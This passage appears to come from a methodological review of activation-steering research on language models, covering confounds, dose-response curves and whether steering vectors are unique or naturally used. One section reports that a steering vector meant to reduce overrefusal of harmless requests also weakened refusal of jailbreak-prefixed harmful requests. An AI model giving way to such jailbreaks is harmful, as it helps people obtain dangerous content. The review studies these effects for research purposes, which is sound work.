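| Qwen3-14B | +1 of 64 | 0 of 64 | Fail |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | +11 of 64 | +2 of 64 | Pass |

The replies support the opposite conclusions from the scores. Qwen had the only score that improved for both kinds of user, yet its replies hardly changed. DeepSeek's scores suggested opposition on both measures, but its replies became more accurate when the user was wrong and no less accurate when the user was right. Perhaps DeepSeek seldom writes anything like the answers the researchers gave it to score. Or a push toward disagreement may lead it to state the facts, which it gets right. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

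DeepSeek's pass is based on 64 facts, and nearly all the replies reached the 64-token limit. The researchers planned to use an automatic judge to compare the steered replies with those from their matched controls, but the judge agreed too poorly with the human raters to be relied on. The human ratings therefore support the claim that steering made DeepSeek correct more mistakes, but they don't show whether other vectors would have done as well.

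*What Does Activation Steering Control?* also found that multiple-choice scores and written answers disagreed. The researchers rebuilt three CAA vectors for Llama 2 Chat and had judge models rate the written answers from 0 to 10, after checking the judges against human scores. The refusal vector greatly raised the multiple-choice score for refusal but barely changed the written answers (−0.13, with an interval that included zero). The sycophancy vector lowered its multiple-choice score by 0.48 but made the written answers more sycophantic by 1.11 points. Hallucination rose on both measures. A researcher who used only multiple-choice questions would have overrated the refusal vector and dismissed the sycophancy vector.

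### Likely answers and correct answers

Models usually give correct answers a higher probability than wrong ones, so a correctness direction computed as "correct minus wrong" is largely also "likely minus unlikely". *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) separated correctness from probability. It defines an answer basin as all the texts a model could write that reach the same answer, and the basin's mass as the total probability of those texts.

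The steering vectors for Gemma-3-4B came from questions in BBQ, a test of social bias, and SafetyBench, a test of safety knowledge, on which the correct answer was also the model's more likely output. The model was then steered at ten doses on two groups of new questions. Before steering, the correct answer was more likely in one group, and a wrong answer was more likely in the other.

On both datasets, the same vector with the same sign favoured whichever answer was ahead, whether it was correct or wrong.

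The average probability of the correct answer can still rise steadily if that answer already leads on most of the test questions. In an invented example, the correct answer starts ahead on 80 of 100 questions, with a probability of 0.70, and behind on the other 20, with a probability of 0.30. Steering only multiplies the log-odds, which increases the leading answer's advantage on every question, whether or not that answer is correct.

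| Log-odds multiplied by | Correct answer ahead (80 questions) | Wrong answer ahead (20 questions) | Average probability of the correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no steering) | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.62 |
| 1.5 | 0.78 | 0.22 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.16 | 0.71 |

The last column shows a monotonic dose-response for "correctness", even though the vector has no information about which answers are correct. The vector only widens the lead of whichever answer is already ahead, so the model gets the same 80 questions right at every dose. Cho and colleagues measured an error rate, and it fell. If they scored the model's most likely answer each time, a vector that only widens leads cannot explain their result, though other rival explanations still could.

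Yu and colleagues found further evidence that likelihood affects such vectors. They built another set from questions on which the wrong answer was more likely, again subtracting wrong from correct. In a two-dimensional projection, these vectors pointed roughly the opposite way from those built on ordinary questions, although the labels meant the same thing. They also trained a classifier only on pairs of wrong answers, to identify which of the two was more likely under the model. On four-choice science questions, the classifier for Qwen2.5-7B scored the correct answer highest 78 per cent of the time. Choosing the answer with the highest average token log-probability was correct 50 per cent of the time.

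The paper's subtitle, *We Are Not Probing or Steering Concepts*, claims more than the steering experiment can support. The reversal comes from one fairly small model, and the researchers describe no random vectors in that test, so we don't know how many other directions would also help whichever answer the model initially preferred. But the check is easy for anyone with a correctness vector to run, since it only requires sorting the test questions by the model's initial preference and plotting a separate curve for each group.

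### How balanced letters can hide a large effect

Balancing the answer letters is a standard precaution, and on NormBank, averaging over all six assignments isolated the effect of meaning. But averaging over balanced letters can also make an intervention with a large effect appear to have none. *The Internal Anatomy of Strategic Choice in Large Language Models* reports a case of this in models of 70 and 72 billion parameters, which chose between Option J and Option P in simple two-player games. Each game appeared in four forms, so that each letter stood for each action equally often.

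In an early sweep, they added directions for incentive and for choice at relative doses of 0.5 and above. Steering changed the model's decision in 78 to 99 per cent of cases, compared with 10 to 30 per cent for a random direction of the same length. But in every large change, adding the direction produced the letter J and subtracting it produced P, whatever the letters stood for.

Balancing removes such a push from the average, as with the vector that favoured the letter A. Here almost nothing else was left, so the average change was close to zero and a plot of it would be a flat line. That plot would fairly show whether steering favoured the action with the higher payoff, but a reader could easily conclude that steering did nothing. Plotting the probability of J next to the balanced average would show the push as well.

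At smaller doses, from 0.05 to 0.25, the results looked different. With the answer-letter component removed from the incentive direction, steering at layer 65 of 80 shifted both Qwen models' preference toward the better-paid action in all nine games where one action pays more whatever the other player does. It shifted Llama's preference in only five of the nine. At layer 79, removing the letter component eliminated most of the effect, which fits the NormBank finding that letters matter more in late layers.

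The two sweeps are not strictly comparable, because the one with large doses used an earlier version of the incentive direction and the researchers did not repeat it. The alternative readout is still worth running at several doses, because a vector that changes a preference at a relative dose of 0.1 may do little more than switch the answer from one letter to another at 0.5.

### Off-target measures at every dose

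Each experiment so far tested a rival explanation that the researchers had already thought of. To find explanations they haven't considered, they can score concepts and abilities that the vector is not supposed to change. Fan partly did this by recording several feelings at each dose.

Goyal and Daumé, in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, set out a method for choosing such measures. Their target was overrefusal, the habit of refusing harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. They measured three kinds of side effect:

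- General abilities, which should have nothing to do with refusal, such as fluency, general knowledge and arithmetic.
- Closely related behaviour that ought to stay the same, here the refusal of requests that really are harmful.
- The same related behaviour under changed conditions, here harmful requests that begin with a jailbreak, a text meant to trick the model into complying.

The table gives the results for difference-of-means vectors. Each side effect is the score with steering minus the score without it. Safety is 100 minus a harmfulness score from a separate model. The examples of desired behaviour included refusals of harmful requests, to try to protect safety.

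| Model | Harmless requests answered (%) | General knowledge (points) | Safety on harmful requests | Safety with a jailbreak added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84 → 92 | −7 | 97 → 93 | 55 → 27 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 68 → 100 | +1 | 95 → 87 | 92 → 77 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 84 → 94 | −3 | 88 → 86 | 60 → 44 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 63 → 81 | 0 | 92 → 96 | 60 → 44 |

The vectors mostly look precise in the first three columns of scores, but the last column suggests that they made the models more compliant in general, not just better at recognising harmless requests. Goyal and Daumé found that the activations for harmful requests with a jailbreak attached lay close to those for harmless requests. This is a likely reason for the broader compliance, because a vector that makes the model more likely to answer harmless requests would also make it more likely to answer the jailbreaks.

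Part of the contrast between the last two columns may come from the scale. If a model refuses nearly every plainly harmful request, it takes a large push toward compliance to change many of its answers. If we treat the safety scores as proportions and convert them to log-odds, Llama 3.1 lost 0.9 on plain requests and 1.2 with a jailbreak, and Llama 3.2 lost 1.0 and 1.2. Those losses are much closer to each other than the raw losses of 4 and 28 points. The scale does not explain the results for Qwen, which lost 0.2 and 0.6, or for Gemma, whose safety on plain requests went up. Off-target measures are most sensitive when the unsteered score is far from its minimum and maximum.

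Goyal and Daumé tuned the strength of each vector to maximize compliance with harmless requests while minimizing compliance with harmful ones. This selected against damage to plain refusals, but nothing in the tuning protected the models against jailbreaks. Researchers should keep at least some off-target measures out of the choice of layer and dose.

They reported one tuned strength per method. A dose-response study should report the same measures at every dose, along with output quality. If formality rises by half as much as honesty at each dose, the vector probably carries both, and a smaller coefficient will reduce both effects together. If arithmetic holds steady over most of the range and then collapses, general damage is more likely the cause, and the researcher can avoid it by staying below that dose. The researcher should also score random vectors on the same measures, to show whether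 a side effect is specific to this vector.

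## Whether the direction is unique and whether the model uses it

A vector can pass all these tests without being unique or being a direction the model itself uses. Uniqueness and natural use are the strongest claims people make from a dose-response curve, and each needs its own kind of experiment.

### The null-space proof

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that steering cannot single out one vector. Let J be the matrix that lists how much each token's score changes as each entry of the activation increases. Each row of J is the gradient of one token's score. For small doses,

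scores(h + αv) ≈ scores(h) + αJv

Now take a vector v₀ for which Jv₀ = 0, so that adding it changes no score. All such vectors together form the null space of J. Then

J(v + v₀) = Jv + Jv₀ = Jv

and v and v + v₀ have the same first-order effect on every token at every dose. Any multiple of v₀ would do as well, so there are infinitely many equivalent vectors. Suppose, for example, that activations have three entries and there are two tokens, one whose score depends only on the first entry and one whose score depends only on the second. The vectors (2, 1, 0) and (2, 1, 5) then change the scores identically, although they are 66 degrees apart.

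The proof applies only if the null space contains a nonzero vector. Nothing guarantees this, because a model's vocabulary has many more tokens than its activations have entries. Venkatesh and Kurapath assume that the output hardly responds to most directions. As evidence, they counted the directions in which activations vary appreciably across 200 prompts. They found 57 to 63 out of 4,096 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and 116 to 139 out of 2,048 in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct.

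That count measures how many directions the activations vary along. The later layers might respond strongly to a direction along which activations rarely vary, and the researchers acknowledge that they did not check whether the directions of variation match the ones the later layers respond to. The sample size also limits the count. If they took one activation from each prompt, the activations from 200 prompts could vary in at most 199 directions, whatever the model.

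At small doses, a dose-response curve for one readout cannot identify a unique vector, even without a null space. The curve's slope at zero dose is g · v, where g is the readout's gradient and v is the direction being added. Adding any vector orthogonal to g to v leaves that slope unchanged, and in a 4,096-dimensional space those vectors span 4,095 dimensions.

But all these equivalent vectors have the same component along g and differ only in components that don't affect the readout. Even if a model represented formality in exactly one direction, adding such components to that direction would still produce a vector that works. The argument therefore rules out the claim that only this exact vector works, but leaves open whether one component of the vector produces the whole effect.

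### How demanding the equivalence tests were

Venkatesh and Kurapath also tested equivalence directly. They built difference-of-means vectors for formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness, and used them to steer both models at the middle layer. They then added a random perpendicular component to each vector and compared the outputs on 100 new prompts. Existing classifiers scored the traits. They measured the effect with Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the scores, and counted anything below 0.2 as negligible.

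With ten random pieces per trait, d averaged 0.119 for Llama and 0.131 for Qwen. Two independent samples of 100 from the same distribution would differ by about 0.11 on average, so these results are close to what chance alone would produce. The scores with and without the added piece also stayed close together as α rose from 0 to 3.

Other results were less tidy. With 50 random pieces, the average d was between 0.24 and 0.29 for sentiment in both models and for politeness in Llama. In a test of different prompt types, the average reached about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness on the prompts most like those used to build the vectors. The researchers attributed this to the classifiers' higher variance on those traits, but higher variance should make Cohen's d smaller, because it divides by the spread of the scores.

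The difficulty of the main test depends on two numbers that the paper does not give, one of which is the length of v. The added piece had a length of 1, while v was a raw difference between averages. Adding the piece would turn v by 45 degrees if v also had length 1, but by less than 6 degrees if v had length 10. In the second case, the test would compare two nearly identical vectors.

The other is how much v itself moved the traits. If steering with v raised formality by a d of 2, a gap of 0.12 between two vectors would be trivial. If it raised formality by only 0.2, a vector that had lost half its effect would still pass.

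A further experiment avoids the first problem because the added piece had the same length as v. It measured the distance between two sets of next-token scores, treating each set as a vector. The table shows four of the ten combinations of model and trait.

| Model and trait | No steering to v | v to v plus the orthogonal piece | v to a random vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, formality | 43.7 | 40.9 | 57.8 |
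| Qwen, truthfulness | 113.1 | 118.2 | 165.9 |
| Llama, formality | 119.1 | 64.4 | 136.6 |
| Llama, politeness | 116.9 | 98.7 | 144.3 |

The orthogonal piece moved Qwen's scores 85 to 105 per cent as far as steering did, and Llama's 54 to 84 per cent as far. If the piece lay in the null space, the middle column would be close to zero.

Venkatesh and Kurapath emphasise that the middle column is always smaller than the last, with ratios from 0.47 to 0.73. Geometry alone predicts this. Going from v to v plus the orthogonal piece adds one vector of the same length as v. Going from v to a random vector removes v and adds the random vector, and because these two steps are perpendicular and equal in length, together they cover √2 times the distance of one. If the model were equally sensitive to every direction, the ratio would be 1/√2, or 0.71, and in Qwen it ranged from 0.67 to 0.73. In Llama,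 v moved the scores further than the orthogonal piece did, which lowers the ratio. For Llama's formality vector, Pythagoras's theorem gives √(119.1² + 64.4²) = 135.4 for the last column, and the measured value was 136.6.

So orthogonal pieces do change the output, but mostly in ways that a formality classifier ignores, as we should expect of random vectors.

### Two sentiment vectors that point different ways

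Adding a piece to v leaves all of v in place, so a vector that points in a very different direction and works just as well would be stronger evidence that v is not unique. Venkatesh and Kurapath compared each difference-of-means vector with the first principal component of the same activations, the direction in which they vary most. The cosines between the two ranged from −0.54 to +0.32, but the largest d between their effects was 0.25. The two sentiment vectors for Llama were 123 degrees apart, with a d of 0.19.

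The principal component and the difference-of-means vector may give equivalent results because sentiment in Llama responds to many directions, or because neither vector moves the sentiment score much. Comparing each vector with no steering would help distinguish these explanations, as would reversing the principal component, whose sign is arbitrary. If the principal component and its reverse both matched the difference-of-means vector, the sentiment score would have to be insensitive to the sign of the steering vector.

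A d of 0.19 is also weak evidence of equivalence. With 100 independent scores per vector, its 95 per cent interval would run from about −0.1 to +0.5, which includes differences well above the researchers' threshold.

The effects Luo and colleagues measured at different cosines are better evidence on uniqueness, because they show that a readout can depend on direction without being specific to one vector.

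### When orthogonal components matter

Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, that orthogonal components help determine whether steering works. They start from the fact that a d-dimensional space has at most d mutually perpendicular directions. If a model represents more concepts than that, some of their directions must overlap, and adding one concept will disturb others.

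For each prompt, they define the axis as the difference between its activation and the activation of a fluent answer that expresses the concept. The axis is a sum of contributions from many concepts. For example, if the target concept contributes (3, 2) and all the others together contribute (1, −2), the vertical parts cancel and the sum is (4, 0), so the axis is horizontal. A real steering vector, averaged over other prompts, will not lie exactly along this prompt's axis. It favours the target concept if it tilts upwards and the other concepts if it tilts downwards.

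The name comes from the shape this gives each prompt, an axis with a plane across it. Directions in the plane that help the concept emerge form a "sensitive sector". Gao and colleagues prove that when there are more concepts than dimensions, different mixtures of concepts can produce the same axis. Researchers therefore cannot locate a prompt's sensitive sector from the axis and the steering vector.

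To test the theory, they steered Gemma-2B-IT and Llama 2 7B Chat toward 100 concepts. They split each steering vector into a part along the prompt's axis and a part orthogonal to it, then shrank the orthogonal part in 25 steps. A judge model labelled each answer as normal, related to the concept or corrupted. As the orthogonal part shrank, both the concept and corrupted text appeared only at higher steering coefficients.

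These results are compatible with those of Venkatesh and Kurapath, because the two teams removed or added different orthogonal components. A random orthogonal component is mostly irrelevant to any one concept, but the one in the cylinder experiment came from the steering vector itself and probably contains much of what the training examples had in common.

The shrinking also lowers the dose. If a steering vector has a cosine of 0.5 with a prompt's axis, removing the orthogonal part halves its length, so the same coefficient gives half the relative dose. A smaller dose would delay both the concept and the damage even if the orthogonal part had no special role. Rescaling every shrunken vector to its original length would remove this problem.

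Gao and colleagues report more direct evidence from a second experiment. For a single prompt, they optimised vectors of 20 different lengths to make a chosen target sentence likely. They took the main direction of those vectors as the axis and the next two directions as the plane, then varied the position in the plane while keeping the position along the axis fixed. In their main example, the target sentence became steadily more likely along the axis on one side of the plane and less likely on the other. The side where it became more likely stayed in roughly the same place as the push grew stronger.

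Here the orthogonal component clearly changed the outcome, but sectors alone are weak support for the full theory. In any plane where the readout has a slope, moving in a small circle raises the readout on one half of the circle and lowers it on the other. The optimisation also selected directions that affect the target sentence, so a plane chosen at random would probably have shown much fainter sectors.

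Gao and colleagues also checked whether prompts with similar axes respond alike. They found essentially no correlation (−0.034) between the similarity of two axes and the difference between the doses at which the concept first appeared. Their theory predicts this, but so would any theory in which something other than the axis determines the response. Noise in the measured doses would also hide a modest relationship. They describe the hypothesis as a conceptual framework, not a directly verifiable property of models.

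If they are right, the best direction for a concept differs from prompt to prompt, so it is a mistake to look for a single one. That would help explain why about a third of individual questions moved the wrong way in Braun's experiments.

### One concept, several directions

Changing the format of the examples can also change the direction. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2026) studies function vectors, which are sums of the outputs of a few attention heads, the parts of a layer that carry information from one token to another. The researchers pick the heads that contribute most to the right answer when the prompt contains examples of a task, such as giving a word's antonym. For the same task, vectors from open-ended and multiple-choice questions were nearly orthogonal.

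The vectors had different effects on one prompt, which mixed antonyms with French translations and ended with "salty". In the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, a function vector built from English antonyms raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 percentage points. One built from French antonyms promoted the beginnings of French words, and one built from multiple-choice questions raised the probability of an opening bracket by 53 points.

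Opiełka and colleagues then looked for heads whose outputs were similar whenever the concept was the same, whatever the format. Vectors from these heads raised "sweet" by 49, 54 and 35 points for the three formats. Their effects were generally smaller than those of the best function vectors but depended less on the format. The two sets of heads hardly overlapped, with 1, 0, 4 and 1 of the top 20 heads in common in the four models.

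The attention heads that most affected the model's answers were not the ones that represented the concept most consistently. A strong steering effect is therefore poor evidence that a vector is the model's general representation of a concept.

Correctness directions vary between datasets too. Cho and colleagues trained one classifier on TruthfulQA and another on HaluEval, a dataset of hallucinated answers. The cosine between the two directions had a magnitude of only 0.08. Classifiers trained on TruthfulQA scored worse than chance on HaluEval, although those trained on HaluEval were almost perfect on it. Calling either direction "the correctness direction" without naming the dataset is therefore misleading.

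### Steering at natural size

If a steering vector recreates a state that the model normally enters, it should work when it is about as large as the change that normally produces that state. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* tests this with function vectors. Each prompt contained ten examples of a task and then a question. One version of the prompt gave every example its right answer, and the other attached the same answers to the wrong examples. The difference between the two activations at the last token is the natural change that goes with representing the task.

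The researchers steered Qwen2.5-7B toward putting verbs in the past tense and Llama-3.1-8B toward translating English into Spanish, using 64 new prompts for each. They measured how much steering raised the log-probability of the right answer relative to an alternative. As a reference, they ran the shuffled prompt with the last token's activation replaced by the one from the correct prompt, at the chosen layer and every later layer. With this replacement, the right answer was more likely than the alternative on all 64 prompts for both models. The table gives each steering effect as a fraction of the replacement's effect.

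| Intervention at one layer | Qwen, past tense | Llama, Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Steering vector at its usual size | 0.544 | 0.824 |
| Steering vector at natural size | 0.007 | 0.017 |
| Activation from the correct prompt | 0.014 | −0.015 |

At their usual size, the vectors were 77 times as long as the median natural change in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama. They had almost no effect when scaled down to natural size.

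The vectors may still have worked at small doses. If the effect were proportional to length, cutting Qwen's vector to 1/77 of its size would reduce the effect from 0.544 to 0.007, which matches the measured result. For Llama, the same calculation gives 0.032, within the margin of error of the measured 0.017. A sweep of doses from natural size upwards might well have produced a smooth rising curve in both models, with most of the curve far beyond the range of natural changes.

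The last row is more informative because it involves no steering vector. Putting the model's own activation from the correct prompt into the shuffled run also had almost no effect, so the change that the correct prompt causes at that token and layer was not enough to produce the behaviour. The model may hold the task information at earlier tokens, spread it over several activations, or compute it in later layers. The researchers say their test cannot rule out any of these.

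The way the researchers built the vectors makes the last possibility quite likely. They built them from the outputs of heads in later layers than the ones where they added the vectors, so in an ordinary run those outputs would not yet exist at that point. The vectors may still represent something the model uses, but the researchers added them early and in a very large dose.

### Other directions of the same length

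Such large vectors might work through their size alone. The researchers therefore tried four other directions at the full length of the steering vector.

| Direction, at the steering vector's length | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Steering vector for the task | 0.54 | 0.82 |
| The prompt's own natural change | 0.61 | −0.10 |
| Average natural change from other prompts | 0.61 | 0.09 |
| Steering vector for a different task | 0.67 | −0.03 |
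| One random direction | 0.18 | −0.32 |

Llama responded only to the intended vector. In Qwen, three other directions were at least as effective at moving the answer toward the past tense, including a vector for an entirely different task, although the random direction had much less effect. Since several quite different directions worked, the intended direction is not unique in Qwen.

Qwen's natural direction had almost no effect at its natural size, but when the researchers made it 77 times longer, it had 61 per cent of the reference's effect. Steering in Qwen could therefore be amplifying a weak natural signal. There was no sign of this in Llama, whose natural direction failed at both sizes. Llama's greater selectivity is stronger evidence that its vector is special, but not that the vector copies a natural state.

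The researchers warn against treating this as a general difference between the models. They used one task and one layer for each model, and chose both because steering worked well there. The two columns therefore differ in model, task, layer and dose.

In the first of two further tests of what happens after the push, the researchers added a vector and subtracted it at a later layer. If the layers in between had turned the push into a lasting internal state, the effect should survive the subtraction. In all 14 cases, the task-specific effect disappeared unless they subtracted the vector late in the network, around layers 18 to 25. By then, unrelated vectors of the same length had also begun to affect the answers, so there was no sign that the push quickly became a lasting state.

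In the second test, they changed which of two arbitrary labels stood for the correct answer. The unsteered models usually followed the new labels, but the steering effect did not shift to the new correct label. This fits the NormBank result, where the vectors' effects often depended on the letter C instead of its meaning.

### An edit that the model goes on computing from

*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* also provides much stronger evidence for natural use in one case. The researchers fine-tuned models on a puzzle with eight possible states, each combining a cell in a two-by-two grid with a hidden bit. A series of moves changes the state. The cell depends only on which moves the models have read, but the bit also depends on their order, so the models have to track the bit. They learned to write down the state after every move.

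The researchers then edited the activation at the token for the hidden bit to resemble the activation for the opposite bit, without changing the written token. If the model computes its next state from that activation, it should apply the next move to the edited bit. But if the edit only pushes the model toward a particular answer, the next move should make no difference.

The experiments used two sets of rules, Q8 and D8, which update the bit differently. The results below are for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, on puzzles where the competing explanations predict different answers.

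| Test | Q8 | D8 |
|---|---|---|
| Next bit follows from the edited state | 80% | 91% |
| The same, after a random edit | about 2% | about 2% |
| Lead of the actual next move over a different move | 57 points | 68 points |
| Follows the next move / copies the continuation from the source of the edit | 80% / 20% | 90% / 10% |

For the last row, the researchers copied the activation from another puzzle in which the edited bit actually occurred but the next bit was different. The model usually applied the current move instead of reproducing the other puzzle's next bit. If the activation had simply carried an answer, the model would have reproduced that bit.

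The model also continued from the edited state. When it wrote its own sequence of states, its final answer was consistent with the edit 85 per cent of the time in D8 and 72 per cent in Q8. The immediate effect in Q8 fell just short of the threshold the researchers had set in advance. The main results were at least as strong in Mistral-7B.

A classifier could read the hidden bit at the edited token perfectly in every version of the model, including the one without fine-tuning. The edit redirected the next state only in the versions that had learned to write out the states. (The other versions were also poor at working out the next state, so they had little chance to show any use of the bit.)

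Honesty and formality have no such update rule, so this test is hard to apply to them. A rough equivalent would be to steer once, early in a conversation, and then ask questions whose answers should change in different ways if the model had really adopted the concept. The researchers note that their positive result comes from a controlled puzzle with written intermediate states and may not extend to ordinary language.

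They also steered the Q8 model with a function vector, which produced the intended next bit 64 per cent of the time, nearly as often as the direct edit. But only 6 to 13 per cent of the vector's squared length lay in the 16 dimensions that the edit had used, so the researchers conclude that it did not work mainly by writing to those dimensions.

The reported figures don't show whether the vector works only through its overlap with the edit. The vector was about 2.2 times as long as the edit and had a cosine of 0.25 with it, so its component along the edit was about 0.55 times the edit's length (2.2 × 0.25). That could be enough to flip the bit in many puzzles. Removing that component and steering again would show whether the effect depends on it. If the effect survived, two nearly unrelated vectors could give the same answer in a model where we know which activation holds the bit.

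### Removing a direction

Adding a vector tests whether more of a direction is enough to produce a behaviour (sufficiency), while removing the direction tests whether the behaviour depends on it (necessity). A direction can pass one test and fail the other. If a model represents honesty in two directions and either is enough to produce honest answers, adding one of them will raise honesty, but removing it may change nothing. Removing a direction needed for basic grammar would spoil honest answers, but adding more of it would not make the model honest.

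The negative half of a dose sweep is not a removal test. To remove a direction v of length 1, the researcher subtracts exactly as much of it as the activation contains:

h′ = h − (h · v)v

Steering at α = −5 subtracts 5 units every time. An activation with 2 units of the direction ends up with −3, which may push the model toward the opposite concept. Setting the component to exactly zero can also disrupt the model. If activations ordinarily contain about 10 units of the direction and the concept raises this to 11, zero is far outside the normal range. Replacing the component with its average value is less disruptive.

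Cho and colleagues tested whether their correctness direction was necessary by erasing it in five models and measuring how well a classifier could then tell correct answers from incorrect ones. They used AUC, the probability that the classifier rates a random correct answer above a random incorrect one, so 0.5 is chance. After the erasure, AUC fell from 0.91 to 0.51 in Qwen2-7B and ended between 0.48 and 0.51 in all five models.

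They never ran the models with the direction missing, so the test does not show whether the models' own answers depend on it.

The fall to chance is also close to inevitable. If the average activations for correct and incorrect answers differ by a vector m, removing the direction of m makes the two averages equal, and an ordinary linear classifier can then do essentially no better than chance. Cho and colleagues note that removing one direction is enough in theory to do this for any two-way distinction. The test would also succeed for a concept that the model never uses, as long as a linear classifier could detect it.

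The second erasure method trains a classifier, removes the direction it used, trains another on what remains, and repeats. After 32 rounds, the AUC was still 0.72 to 0.75 in the three larger models, which suggests that information about correctness is spread across many directions.

The classifier also worked less well on the models' own answers. On multiple-choice questions from CommonsenseQA, its AUC for Qwen2-7B was 0.96 on answers the researchers supplied but 0.69 on answers the model generated. If the model relied on this direction to answer correctly, we might expect a clearer signal in the answers it generated.

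To test necessity properly, researchers would erase the direction in a running model, as Eftekharizadeh did with a different direction, and see whether the error rate rises. They would also erase random directions and directions derived from scrambled labels, each accounting for as much of the activation, because removing any direction might do some harm.

The puzzle experiment shows that the effects of removal can be hard to interpret as evidence of use. In Q8, cutting one attention link between the hidden bit and the next state eliminated 94 per cent of the edit's effect, and restoring the link brought the effect back. But the model's ordinary predictions stayed intact, which suggests that the bit may have another route when it is unedited. In D8, the effect depended on several links, and cutting four selected links removed 69 per cent of it.

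### How many dimensions the model uses

A model could also use several dimensions for one concept. Cho and colleagues looked for them with distributed alignment search, which learns k directions such that swapping the activations' components along those directions between a correct and an incorrect answer flips the prediction. They varied k and found that the AUC peaked at between one and five dimensions in all five models. They conclude that at most five dimensions carry the causal effect.

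The AUC hardly changes with k, however.

| Dimensions | 1 | 3 | 5 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.751 | 0.741 | 0.762 | 0.750 | 0.735 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.943 | 0.944 | 0.941 | 0.943 | 0.935 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.909 | 0.916 | 0.915 | 0.903 | 0.894 |

A single dimension scored within about 0.01 of the best result in every model. The scores of similar classifiers in the same study typically varied by 0.01 to 0.04 between subsets of the questions, so the exact number of dimensions at the peak means little.

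As with erasure, the researchers used only stored activations, and the predictions came from a classifier. Distributed alignment search normally puts the swapped activation back into the model to check whether the model's output changes. Without that step, the method can show how many dimensions a classifier needs, but it cannot put a limit on how many the model uses.

The researchers did take that step in the puzzle experiment, varying the number of dimensions in the edit and checking the model's next state each time. One dimension was enough for the full effect in Q8, but D8 needed two because the direction that accounted for the most variation did not work on its own. Anyone who chose a single direction for D8 from the activations alone would have picked the wrong one.
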